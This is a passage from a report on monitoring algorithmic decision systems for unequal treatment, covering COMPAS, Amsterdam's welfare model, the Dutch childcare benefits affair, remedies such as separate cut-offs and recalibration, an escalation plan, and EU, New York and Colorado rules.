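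The Broward figures suggest that the initial two years without a verdict matter more than Baumeister and colleagues claim. They argue that these years "bear comparatively little weight" because counties use such tools for a long time. But the county scored 18,610 people in 2013 and 2014, all before the monitor would have had a single complete outcome. If the whole two years resembled the 15 months for which ProPublica had usable data on non-reoffenders, the county wrongly flagged about 1,850 Black and white defendants in that time. About 600 of the Black defendants in that group would not have been flagged if their false positive rate had matched that of white defendants.

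Broward adopted COMPAS in 2008. If the gap was there from the start, monitoring two-year outcomes would still have revealed it in about 2010, some six years before ProPublica's article. The county could also have avoided most of the wait by testing the system on old cases before launch.

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues have since made their method easier to use with *FairMon*, a tool that plots the gaps live and marks each alarm in red. Its rule for comparing how often COMPAS flags reoffenders from each group takes 13 lines of code instead of 30. The tool does not yet protect sensitive group data, which the team leaves to future work.

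### Auditing from outside

Outsiders often have far less data than the organisation itself. One exception is content moderation in the EU, where very large online platforms must file a statement of reasons for their moderation decisions in a public database. Baumeister and colleagues used FairMon to check how the Google Play Store moderated content in December 2025. Software decided more than 90% of the Italian and English cases throughout the month, while the share for German varied widely, often falling below 80% and coming close to 100% at weekends. The researchers did not need to wait for outcomes because they were studying how the company made its decisions. These data are not enough to determine whether German speakers received better or worse decisions as a result.

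More often, an auditor can only submit cases to a system and see what comes back. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested how much the type of response matters. Their models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, using two sets of US data (a 2018 census survey of California and an older benchmark called Adult). The auditor compared men and women, with a tolerance of five percentage points and up to 4,000 queries. It saw either the yes-or-no prediction, the probability behind it, or the raw number from which the model calculates that probability. The table gives the average number of queries for one of the models in each dataset:

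| Data and measure | True gap (points) | Prediction only | Probability | Raw number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, selection rate | 9.2 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult, selection rate | 17.2 | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Census, share of high earners identified | 2.0 | 2,711 | 1,060 | Usually inconclusive |
| Adult, share of high earners identified | 7.5 | Usually inconclusive | Usually inconclusive | Usually inconclusive |

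More detailed responses made it quicker to find gaps in selection rates, but gave no consistent advantage in finding gaps in the share of high earners identified. They also change what the test measures, because a test of probabilities compares the groups' average scores, which can differ even when equal shares pass the cut-off.

Stopping early can leave an audit inconclusive when the gap is close to the limit. In the last row, the audit based on predictions found the violation in only four of 20 runs and reached no conclusion in the other 16. A plain comparison using all 3,362 available cases was right every time, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had used those same cases to define the right answer. Still, an auditor who has already paid for 4,000 queries should use all of them before declaring a result inconclusive. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also warn that their stopping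 rules are practical settings without an exact guarantee about errors, unlike the betting test.

Missing outcomes can hinder an audit more than missing detail. One model, which engineers had adjusted to equalise selection rates on the Adult data, selected men and women at rates that differed by only 0.4 percentage points. But the share of actual high earners it correctly identified differed by 32 points between men and women. An auditor who saw the predictions but not the actual incomes would have approved the model.

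### Models that change during an audit

A full audit can take months, and the owner may want to update the model in the meantime. Ajarra and Basu (2026) argue in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that if an auditor required the new version to give the same answers on all the audited cases, this would rule out almost any real change, because enough fixed answers determine the whole model.

They propose instead that the owner disclose the range of models it might switch to. The auditor then uses the sampled cases to look for models in that range with the same gap in selection rates as the current one. They proved that this is always possible when the range contains a finite number of models, and for some infinite ranges. The auditor doesn't need to work out how the current model makes its decisions.

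This would let a bank replace its software mid-audit without starting again, but only if it is honest about its plans. Two models that each approve 60% of men and 50% of women have the same gap, but they can approve different people, and one may reject far more good borrowers. The result would also need rechecking if the mix of applicants changed.

After updating a system, an organisation will want to know whether the update made it fairer. Ceross and Zhu compare the new model with the old one on the same cases, none of which the engineers used to train either model or to decide on updates. They subtract the old model's gap from the new model's and average the differences over several periods.

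This calculation can underestimate how much a new model has widened a gap. The size of a gap is never negative, so random errors in either direction make a gap of zero look larger than zero. In one of their examples, the old model has a rate of 50% in both groups, while the new one has 50% in one group and 55% in the other. With 2,000 cases in one group and 500 in the other per period, the old model will appear to have a gap of about two points on average. The measured increase will then average about three points, although the true increase is five. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate steadier but still leaves it about two points too low.

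The choice of statistical method can matter just as much. In 2,000 simulated audits, Ceross and Zhu compared two common ways of drawing a margin of error from the same data. Switching from the more cautious method to the other raised the number of correct firm conclusions from 78 to 376, but it also raised the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43, or from about 4% of firm conclusions to 10%. Thirteen of the 43 wrong conclusions were that the gap had shrunk when it had not. An organisation that wants to show that its update worked may be tempted to use whichever method gives a clear answer, so it should choose the method, and the smallest change it will count, before it sees the results.

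They also advise reporting each group's rates separately, since a gap can narrow simply because one group's results got worse.

### What no test can repair

All these methods test the recorded outcome, so a biased label will bias the alarm. Suppose a court scores 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 400 in each group reoffend. The system treats the groups identically, flagging three-quarters of reoffenders and a third of everyone else. Police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in the first group but 45% in the second.

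| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 600 | 600 |
| Reoffended without arrest | 40 | 220 |
| Total recorded as not reoffending | 640 | 820 |
| Of these, flagged | 230 | 365 |
| Measured false positive rate | 36% | 45% |

The true false positive rate is 33% in both groups. But the flags recorded as wrong in the second group include 165 people who did reoffend and avoided arrest, so the system appears to be harsher on the group that police watch less closely. With the best stake, the betting test would typically raise an alarm after about 400 pairs. The alarm would be statistically correct, because the recorded rates do differ. If the court responded by raising the cut-off for the second group, it would create a real disadvantage for the first, whose members already face more arrests for the same conduct.

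More of the same records would only make the court more confident in the mistake. A confidential survey of a random sample of the people it scored could reveal the mistake if their answers were linked to their scores.

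## Acting on what monitoring finds

An alarm shows that recorded results differ between groups, but not why. The cause may be broken data, a new mix of people, a change in policing, or the way staff read the scores, and each needs a different response. If a court retrains its model when the problem is a faulty data feed, the new model will learn the errors in that data.

### Finding the cause

A useful first test is to score a fixed set of old files every month. If their scores change, the software has changed; otherwise, the analyst can examine the new cases.

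| Cause | What changes in the records | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault | One input jumps or goes blank, often on one day or in one office | The original paper files |
| Changed cut-off | The share of people flagged jumps on one date | The spread of scores |
| Changed population | The mix of ages, charges or districts | Flag rates among people with the same inputs |
| Biased label | Recorded outcomes, after a change in policing or record-keeping | Scores, flags and independent measures of offending |
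| Staff using the score differently | Final decisions at a given score | Scores, flags and the system's error rates |

Data faults are usually the easiest to confirm. If a police database starts to count traffic tickets as arrests, the average number of earlier arrests will jump overnight, and a clerk can compare a few dozen entries with the original files.

A group's false positive rate can rise because the group's age mix changes. Suppose a system wrongly flags 50% of young non-reoffenders and 20% of older ones. Last year one group had 100 young and 200 older non-reoffenders, so it received 90 wrong flags, a false positive rate of 30%. This year it has 200 young and 100 older ones, so it receives 120 wrong flags and the rate is 40%, although the system treats each age band as before. The court still has to decide what to do about the 30 additional people wrongly flagged, but it has no reason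 to look for the cause in the latest update.

Label bias is harder to recognise. If police double their patrols in one district, rearrests there will rise even if residents' behaviour has not changed, and the system's flags will seem more accurate. Only a measure that does not depend on the police, such as a survey, can distinguish a change in policing from a change in offending. A label that was biased from the start produces no shift in the court's charts, so the court has to check for this bias even when the charts are flat.

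The court can find a change in how staff use the score by comparing final decisions at each score. If judges used to release 70% of people with a score of 5 in both groups, but now release 70% in one group and 55% in the other, changing the model will not help.

### Different cut-offs

The most limited remedy leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off. It is easy to apply, because an organisation can use it on a supplier's scores without seeing the formula. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested it in eight settings, using seven independent datasets. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer chose the cut-offs, which were meant to equalise selection rates between groups with the least loss of accuracy.

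The evaluation covered 21 combinations of model and setting. The new cut-offs narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest groups in nine of the 14 cases where it began above 20 percentage points, but widened it in three of the four where it began below five. The table gives some of the gaps in percentage points, and the last column shows the results of repeating the test after correcting a measurement problem.

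| Data and groups compared | Model | Before and after | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law students, by race | Logistic regression | 32.9 → 1.1 | |
| Medical survey, by race | Logistic regression | 6.9 → 1.3 | |
| Medical survey, by race | Random forest | 8.9 → 25.3 | 8.6 → 3.7 |
| School maths, by sex | Random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.5 → 0.7 |
| COMPAS, by race | Logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | 38.5 → 18.7 |
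| Farm loans, by type of business | Gradient boosting | 0.9 → 3.1 | |

In all five cases where new cut-offs failed to help with a large gap, one of two corrections solved the problem. In the COMPAS data, the test set held only seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and these tiny groups determined the size of the gap. The new cut-offs helped once the evaluation left out groups with fewer than 30 people. The random forests had almost memorised their training records, so cut-offs chosen on those records worked badly on new people. Choosing the cut-offs on records the model had not seen solved this.

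The evidence that new cut-offs can make a nearly fair system worse is thin. It comes from four cases in two sets of loans. Three of the four got worse, but one of those did so by a tenth of a point, and the other two compare types of business rather than groups of people. This evidence is enough to justify checking the effect of new cut-offs before using them, but not to predict how often they will make a system worse.

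Accuracy fell by up to 16 points in the law student data and by 7 to 13 in the medical survey, but by no more than 3.5 in the COMPAS data. Part of that loss came from changing what the cut-offs were meant to optimise, so the loss from fairness alone could be smaller. A biased label also distorts any measure of this loss, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argued about COMPAS.

Rates can be equal across groups even when the result is worse for everyone. One consumer loan model originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. With new cut-offs the ratio was almost exactly 1, because the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from under 4%, although only 20% defaulted. A lender that looked only at the ratio would have counted this as a success.

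ThresholdOptimizer also decides some cases at random. Two runs on the same people gave different results until the researcher fixed the random seed. A lender would struggle to justify a random decision to an applicant it refused.

### The legal risk of separate cut-offs

If two people have the same score and a bank refuses one because her group has a higher cut-off, it has treated her worse because of her group. In the United Kingdom that is likely to be direct discrimination. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unequal Uncertainty* that direct discrimination cannot be justified, apart from narrow exceptions in statute, so a good motive is no defence. A neutral rule that puts a group at a disadvantage can be lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

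In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who responds to a low selection-rate ratio, which is a possible violation, by lowering the pass mark for one group may therefore commit a clearer violation. In other fields, using separate cut-offs by race can lead to a claim of disparate treatment.

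It is usually safer to use group membership to measure the system, and then change the label, inputs or cut-off for everyone. But statistics cannot determine whether a system is lawful. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) reports that lawyers and data scientists often remain unsure how far statistical methods match the legal test for discrimination.

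### Recalibration

Recalibration changes the probability assigned to each score without changing how the model ranks people. It suits a model that still ranks people well but gives wrong probabilities, often because the base rate has changed.

Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, would have been a candidate. According to Lighthouse Reports, more than half of the cases in its training data carried the label "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants. The model sent anyone with a score above 0.56 for investigation. Suppose that half the training cases and 7% of real applicants needed investigating, and that people in each category otherwise looked the same. To correct the score, convert it to odds and multiply by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old:

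0.56/0.44 × (0.07/0.93)/(0.50/0.50) = 0.096

At odds of 0.096, an applicant just above the cut-off would have had about a 9% chance of needing investigation, not more than 50%.

This correction needs only a good estimate of the new base rate. When it fails, it is usually because it works best for the largest group, as in the surgical models where routine updates closed some gaps and left others. Recalibrating each group separately avoids this, but then two people with the same inputs can get different scores because of their group, which brings back the legal problem. If the label is biased, recalibration only makes the scores match the biased label more closely.

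### Amsterdam's reweighted model

Retraining goes further because it changes the ranking. Engineers may use newer data or give some past cases more weight than others. Amsterdam tried reweighting on Smart Check before the live pilot, but during the pilot the bias returned in a new direction.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not nationality, sex or age. The labels recorded investigators' opinions, which the city admitted were open to interpretation.

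The first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how much depended on the choice of measure:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the option in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes.

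Reweighting removes the link between group and label from the training data. Suppose a file holds 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with that label. Engineers can count each labelled Western case as 1.25 cases and each labelled non-Western case as 0.83, and do the reverse for the unlabelled ones. Both groups then have a rate of 50%, so inputs that merely separate the groups are less useful for predicting the label. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these directions. The method assumes that the difference in labels is mostly bias, and it discards information if the difference is real.

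The gap in the city's chosen measure nearly vanished on the older applications, but the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between groups. Lighthouse Reports later found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had also grown, which the city had not checked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that fixing one group's results could leave hidden problems for others, such as migrant women.

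The model screened nearly 1,600 applications in the 2023 pilot and wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, but chance could explain the difference. If half the applicants were women and about 15% of all applicants were wrongly flagged, the gap would be about three percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applicants. That made it harder to tell whether the applicants had changed or the model had failed.

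Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the city could not "definitely" show that the model was not discriminating. The Pulitzer Center reports that he and others wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias".

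Stopping was reasonable even if some of the gap was due to chance. The model was supposed to send fewer people for investigation and find more errors among them, but it did neither, so the city had no benefit to weigh against the risk.

### New labels and missing outcomes

If the label is the problem, the lasting remedy is to replace it, as the hospital software's manufacturer did when it combined cost with health. This requires finding or collecting data on a better outcome and retraining the model. The organisation also has to recalculate its old monitoring figures with the new label, or the change of label will look like a change in fairness. The new label can also be biased. Recorded illnesses measure need better than spending does, but they undercount illness in patients who rarely see a doctor.

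If the problem is missing outcomes, the organisation can accept a few people whom the system would refuse. In the earlier example, the bank lent to 100 such applicants, chosen at random, and 32 failed to repay. By accepting those losses, the bank learned that the system was turning away more than half of the good borrowers in group B. The bank must then retrain the model or move the cut-off, or the unfairness will remain.

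This method suits loans and job interviews better than bail. A failed loan can also damage the borrower's credit, so the bank should keep these loans small and limit what it reports about them.

### Correcting decisions as they happen

A fairness shield is a program that changes some of a model's decisions before they become final, to keep the gap between groups within a limit. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) designed shields that guarantee the gap stays within the limit over a fixed number of decisions, or over repeated periods, while altering the model's decisions as little as possible.

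Suppose an office will decide ten applications, five from each group, and wants the groups' final approval rates to be within 20 percentage points of each other. After eight decisions, it has approved three of four people in group A and one of four in group B. The shield must now refuse the last person in group A and approve the last person in group B, regardless of their scores. The final rates are 60% and 40%, which just meets the limit.

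A good shield weighs the disadvantages of changing a decision now against the likely disadvantages of a larger correction later, so it tends to change borderline cases early. Some people will still get a different decision because of their group and the order in which they applied, which carries the same legal risk as using separate cut-offs for each group.

Shields also make monitoring harder, because the final decisions will look acceptable even if the model underneath gets steadily worse. An organisation that uses a shield should record what the model recommended and treat a rise in the number of shield corrections as a warning. Shields work best for selection rates, which are known immediately. A shield cannot correct errors as they happen if, for example, a court only learns of them two years later.

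### Sending uncertain cases to people

Many organisations would rather have a person decide cases where the model's prediction is uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. In selective abstention, the system withholds the uncertain prediction and a person decides without it. In selective friction, the person sees the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain.

They measure uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives one outcome a probability of *p*, its entropy is

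*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction, measured in bits, is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when *p* is 50%. With a limit of 0.9, any case with a probability between about 32% and 68% counts as uncertain. Groups with short or patchy records tend to have more such cases, so a rule that never mentions race can still send their cases to a human reviewer more often.

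Whether that reduces discrimination depends on the person. Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 100 in group A and 300 in group B are uncertain cases. The model wrongly refuses 40% of the uncertain cases and 5% of the rest. It therefore turns away 85 good borrowers in group A and 155 in group B. The bank then hands the uncertain cases to loan officers:

| Who decides uncertain cases | Good borrowers refused in A | Good borrowers refused in B | Difference |
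|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 85 | 155 | 70 |
| Officers who refuse 30% in both groups | 75 | 125 | 50 |
| Officers who refuse 30% in A and 45% in B | 75 | 170 | 95 |

In the last row, the officers do better than the model for group A and worse for group B, so human review widens the gap.

*Unequal Uncertainty*, by Sargeant and colleagues, is a legal analysis of two hypothetical cases, so it cannot establish which outcome is more common. It cites a 2023 paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that studied judges setting bail, though it describes them as lenders. Most judges who overrode the algorithm did no better than chance. A small minority beat it on both accuracy and fairness, but nobody knows how to identify them in advance.

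They conclude that warnings are legally safer than withholding predictions. When a system withholds predictions, people with thin records face longer waits and less consistent decisions, and the organisation would have to show that no less harmful method would work. Warnings keep everyone in the same process, but a reviewer may ignore them or treat an uncertain "low risk" as a reason to refuse.

UK law now gives firms an incentive to add a reviewer who does very little. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, most fully automated decisions are lawful if people can contest them and ask for human intervention. Those safeguards are not required when a person is meaningfully involved, and it is not yet clear how much involvement counts as meaningful. Sargeant and colleagues want reviewers to record whether they agreed with the model and why. An organisation can then compare overrides by group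 and stop sending cases to review if review widens the gap between groups.

### Suspension and withdrawal

Suspending a system makes sense when its errors are serious and their cause is unknown. It prevents further harm while staff investigate, but it requires a workable alternative. If staff no longer know how to do the job by hand, managers will be reluctant to switch the system off.

Withdrawing a system is the right step when no tested remedy works or the system brings too little benefit. Rotterdam stopped developing an improved version of its welfare model after examining inputs that could be related to nationality or origin, such as language skills. The Algorithm Register records that the city could not rule out discrimination.

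Neither step guarantees fairer decisions. Amsterdam spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte, and then returned to relying on caseworkers. Those caseworkers had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on their biases but postponed it several times. An organisation that withdraws a system should keep measuring the process that replaces it.

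### Redress for past decisions

Fixing a system helps only future applicants. The organisation also has to find the people the system has already harmed, tell them what happened, reopen their cases and compensate them.

In the invented court, one group's wrong flags rose from 10 to 16. Nobody can tell which six people would not have been flagged under the old pattern, so the court has to review all 16. It should also review flagged people whose two years are not yet up, since a wrong flag may be keeping them in jail now. The reviewer should not see the old score. If the court shared that score with a probation office, it must correct the office's copy too.

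The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows the harm that can result when this work starts late. Tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, many from migrant families, of fraud and demanded that they repay their benefits. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Algorithms caused part of it. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to score claims for the risk of error or fraud, and Amnesty International argues that ethnic discrimination was central to the model's design. According to a summary by BTW Media, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that using a nationality indicator in risk classification was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority also kept a list of people suspected of fraud or gross negligence. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe) describes a feedback loop in which being on the list brought closer scrutiny,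 and data from the list trained the risk models until 2019. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years.

But the model mainly selected people for examination. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, it was a first filter, and officials then checked the claims with the highest scores. The harm was severe largely because of the law and how officials applied it. The University of Antwerp explains that the rules barred officials from considering proportionality, so a missing signature could cost a family tens of thousands of euros. Enbergs and colleagues found that debt collectors also misread a box marked "1x1", which meant only that someone should look at the case again, as proof of fraud and refused those parents a personal payment plan.

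A fairer model would have spread the accusations more evenly between Dutch and migrant families, but each accused family would still have faced the same demand for repayment. Monitoring the model's error rates could have revealed the discrimination in selection, but revealing the harm done by the repayment demands would have required measuring the harm per wrong decision.

The repair has been slow and expensive. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to the Dutch parliament. Recognised parents receive at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The €6.9 billion also includes other help, such as paying off debts.

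The repair scheme also made many mistakes. Its quick first check failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom a full assessment later accepted, about a third of all recognised victims. The agency missed 14,083 of the 17,937 deadlines that courts set for its decisions. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had applied for further damages, and the agency had settled 3,300 of their claims. The government hopes to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027.

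A redress scheme therefore needs monitoring like any other decision system, including a check on whom it wrongly turns away. The Dutch scheme also relied on parents to come forward, and about 69,500 did. An organisation with good logs can contact affected people before they apply, which matters most for those who distrust it or never knew that software was involved.

### An escalation plan

An organisation should decide how it will respond to alarms before the first one occurs, while nobody has a result to defend. Suppose a welfare office receives 1,000 applications a month from each of two groups. Its system flags some for investigation, and staff learn within a month which flags were wrong. Normally the office wrongly investigates 10% of applicants in each group. Anna Visser, the head of benefits, has the authority to stop the system.

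| Stage | Trigger | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A gap above 3 points in one month | An analyst looks for the cause | 5 working days |
| Restriction | The cause is still unknown or uncorrected, or the gap passes 3 points again | No investigation starts unless a caseworker who cannot see the score agrees | Restrict the same day, and test a remedy within 15 working days |
| Suspension | A gap above 8 points, or no successful remedy by the deadline | Visser stops the system and caseworkers screen applications | Same day |
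| Withdrawal | The repaired system fails a two-month trial on new applications, with no effect on applicants | The office ends its use and keeps the records for redress | 90 days after suspension |

With these numbers, chance alone would push the measured gap above three points about once in 40 months, so the analyst will spend little time on false alarms. If the true gap were a steady two points, the measured gap would pass the limit in only about one month in four, and the problem could go unnoticed for several months. A smaller gap could go unnoticed for much longer, so the office should add a CUSUM chart.

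Suppose an update on 1 March raises one group's rate of wrongful investigation to 16%. The results for March are complete at the end of April, and the analyst has found no cause by 7 May, when the restriction begins. By then the office has wrongly investigated about 130 more people than it otherwise would have. It cannot tell which people these are, so its redress list has to include all of the roughly 580 people in both groups whom it has wrongly investigated since 1 March. The office should send letters within 30 days, without waiting for the engineers to finish.

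Visser needs a deputy with the same power when she is away, and a contract that lets her stop the system without the supplier's consent. Her pay should not depend on the money the system saves. She can stop it alone, but restarting it should require approval from a second official who has seen the trial results for each group.

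## Who must monitor, and what monitoring has achieved

A welfare office that adopted an escalation plan today would usually do so by choice. As of December 2026, New York City requires yearly audits of hiring software, and Colorado is about to require explanations for people disadvantaged by an automated decision. The European Union has passed a law requiring monitoring, but that requirement does not apply yet. Outsiders have monitored a few American systems for years under a statute, a settlement or a private agreement, and those cases give some idea of what monitoring can achieve.

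### The European duty to monitor

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring and in lending to individuals. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

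The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 72*, as published online by the European Commission, requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The regulation does not postpone Article 72 by name, but it does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Since Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, it is in practice postponed too.

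The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to trained people with real authority. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. This requirement comes closest to a legal duty to act on what monitoring finds.

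Several gaps could weaken it:

- Article 72 names no measure of unequal treatment. The requirements it refers to include looking for bias in training data, so a provider could hardly ignore the subject, but it has a lot of freedom to choose what to count.
- Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, with a minimum of six months. A bank that waits two years to see who repays could delete its logs before it knows which decisions were wrong, unless a regulator insists on a longer period.
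- Police forces do not have to share "sensitive operational data" with the provider. For a system that directs patrols, this could include the patrol records needed to detect a feedback loop.
- A bank counts as having met the deployer's monitoring duty if it follows the internal governance rules in financial law, which were not written to compare errors between groups.

Older systems may be exempt. If a private employer adopts a hiring tool in November 2027, the duties will apply only if someone later makes significant changes to its design. Public authorities must make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030. The weakness of this exemption is that a system can become less fair even if engineers don't change it, as the surgical models in the Veterans Affairs study did on several measures.

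### The American rules

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to private employers and city agencies that use certain software in hiring or promotion. They must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use the software. The audit compares selection rates by sex and race. The law does not set a passing score, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software. As Galdón-Clavell points out, the law also does not cover the rest of the hiring process, such as what recruiters do with the scores.

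Colorado went further in 2024 with its first AI law, which would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems. Developers would also have had to disclose known risks of discrimination within 90 days, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The state delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law does not require impact assessments, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

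The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential public services made on or after 1 January 2027. It does not list bail or sentencing, and it exempts most decisions by hospitals and health insurers. Its main duties would probably not apply to COMPAS or to the hospital software that used cost as a stand-in for illness.

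When a system contributes to a decision that goes against someone, the organisation must explain the system's role within 30 days. The person can then ask which version of the software the organisation used and where the data came from, correct factual errors, and request a review by a human with the power to overturn the decision. The reviewer must look at the original evidence and not simply accept the software's answer. The organisation has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

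These rights help people with individual complaints. A rejected applicant can learn which version of a program assessed her, but not how often that version rejects women. The bill requires the developer to supply instructions for monitoring, but it does not require the user to monitor anything.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the start date. According to the law firm Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), the start also depends on the state attorney general finishing the necessary rules, though the bill's clause on dates contains no such condition. Skadden reports that the federal government has ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws.

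Federal policy has also changed direction. The Department of Justice and other agencies warned in the *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that data containing historical bias could lead software to discriminate unlawfully, and promised to apply existing law to such software. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law against neutral rules that have a disparate impact. An order cannot repeal a statute, so job applicants can still sue on these grounds. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025), the law firm Fisher Phillips expected fewer cases from federal agencies but more from states and private individuals.

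| Law | Regular bias audit | Continuous monitoring | Action on results | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, by provider and deployer | Yes, including suspension if people are at risk | December 2027 for most decisions about people |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, every year | No | No | July 2023 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No | No | Only for individuals who ask | January 2027 |
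| US federal discrimination law | No | No | If a court finds a violation or the parties settle | In force, but agencies give disparate impact low priority |

### Three years of audits in New York

Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) was an early check on Local Law 144. According to Legal Reader, a legal news site, the researchers looked for published audits from 391 employers and found 18, or under 5%. Galdón-Clavell notes that 96% of the published audits reported ratios that passed the four-fifths benchmark.

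The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city's rules limit this to three situations: the software's output is the only factor, it counts for more than any other factor, or the employer uses it to override other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer whose recruiters say they give a software score the same weight as an interview can conclude that it does not. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer uses such software at all.

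This freedom also makes the 96% figure hard to interpret. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools, and 80 pass and 20 fail. If 20 of those that passed and one of those that failed publish their results, 95% of the published audits will be passes, even though a fifth of the tools failed. Employers may also pass because their tools are fair, or because totals across jobs hide the gaps, as they did with the pymetrics games.

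Compliance did not improve much in the following months. The Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found about 25 companies with published audits in September 2024 and no enforcement by the city. Some employers had stopped using AI hiring tools so that the law would not apply to them. They may have returned to human screening, which has its own biases and which Local Law 144 does not require them to audit.

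The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In the audit, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller found problems in how the city handled complaints and mistakes in its reviews of employers' compliance. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

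The city also relied on its agencies to say which AI tools they used, according to a second state audit that City & State New York (2026) covered in August 2026. A city spokesman replied that the latest annual list, published in March, contained a record number of tools. A longer list is useful, but it does not show how many tools agencies failed to report.

New York's experience suggests that a law works poorly when employers decide whether it covers them and the enforcement agency waits for complaints. It is weaker evidence against audits, because so few employers published one. Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved or how other applicants fared, so a complaint system is likely to miss most violations even if staff handle every complaint well.

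### What vendors know and users do not

Even an employer that takes monitoring seriously may lack information it needs, because the vendor is the one that knows how the software works, what data it learned from and when an update changed it. The employer knows whom it interviewed and hired, and how well those people later did the job. In Barcelona, the vendor did not show the job agency or the auditors its matching method or any fairness tests it had run. The agency had no record of which candidates the software left out of search results, and it did not systematically record what happened after it sent a shortlist to an employer.

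A vendor can also combine data from many employers, which can reveal disparities that none of them could detect alone. In the earlier example, an employer accepts 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. With 20 applicants in each group, chance could easily explain the gap. But if ten employers of that size use the same software with the same results, the vendor has 200 applicants in each group, and chance becomes a poor explanation. The vendor should still check each employer and type of job as well as the total.

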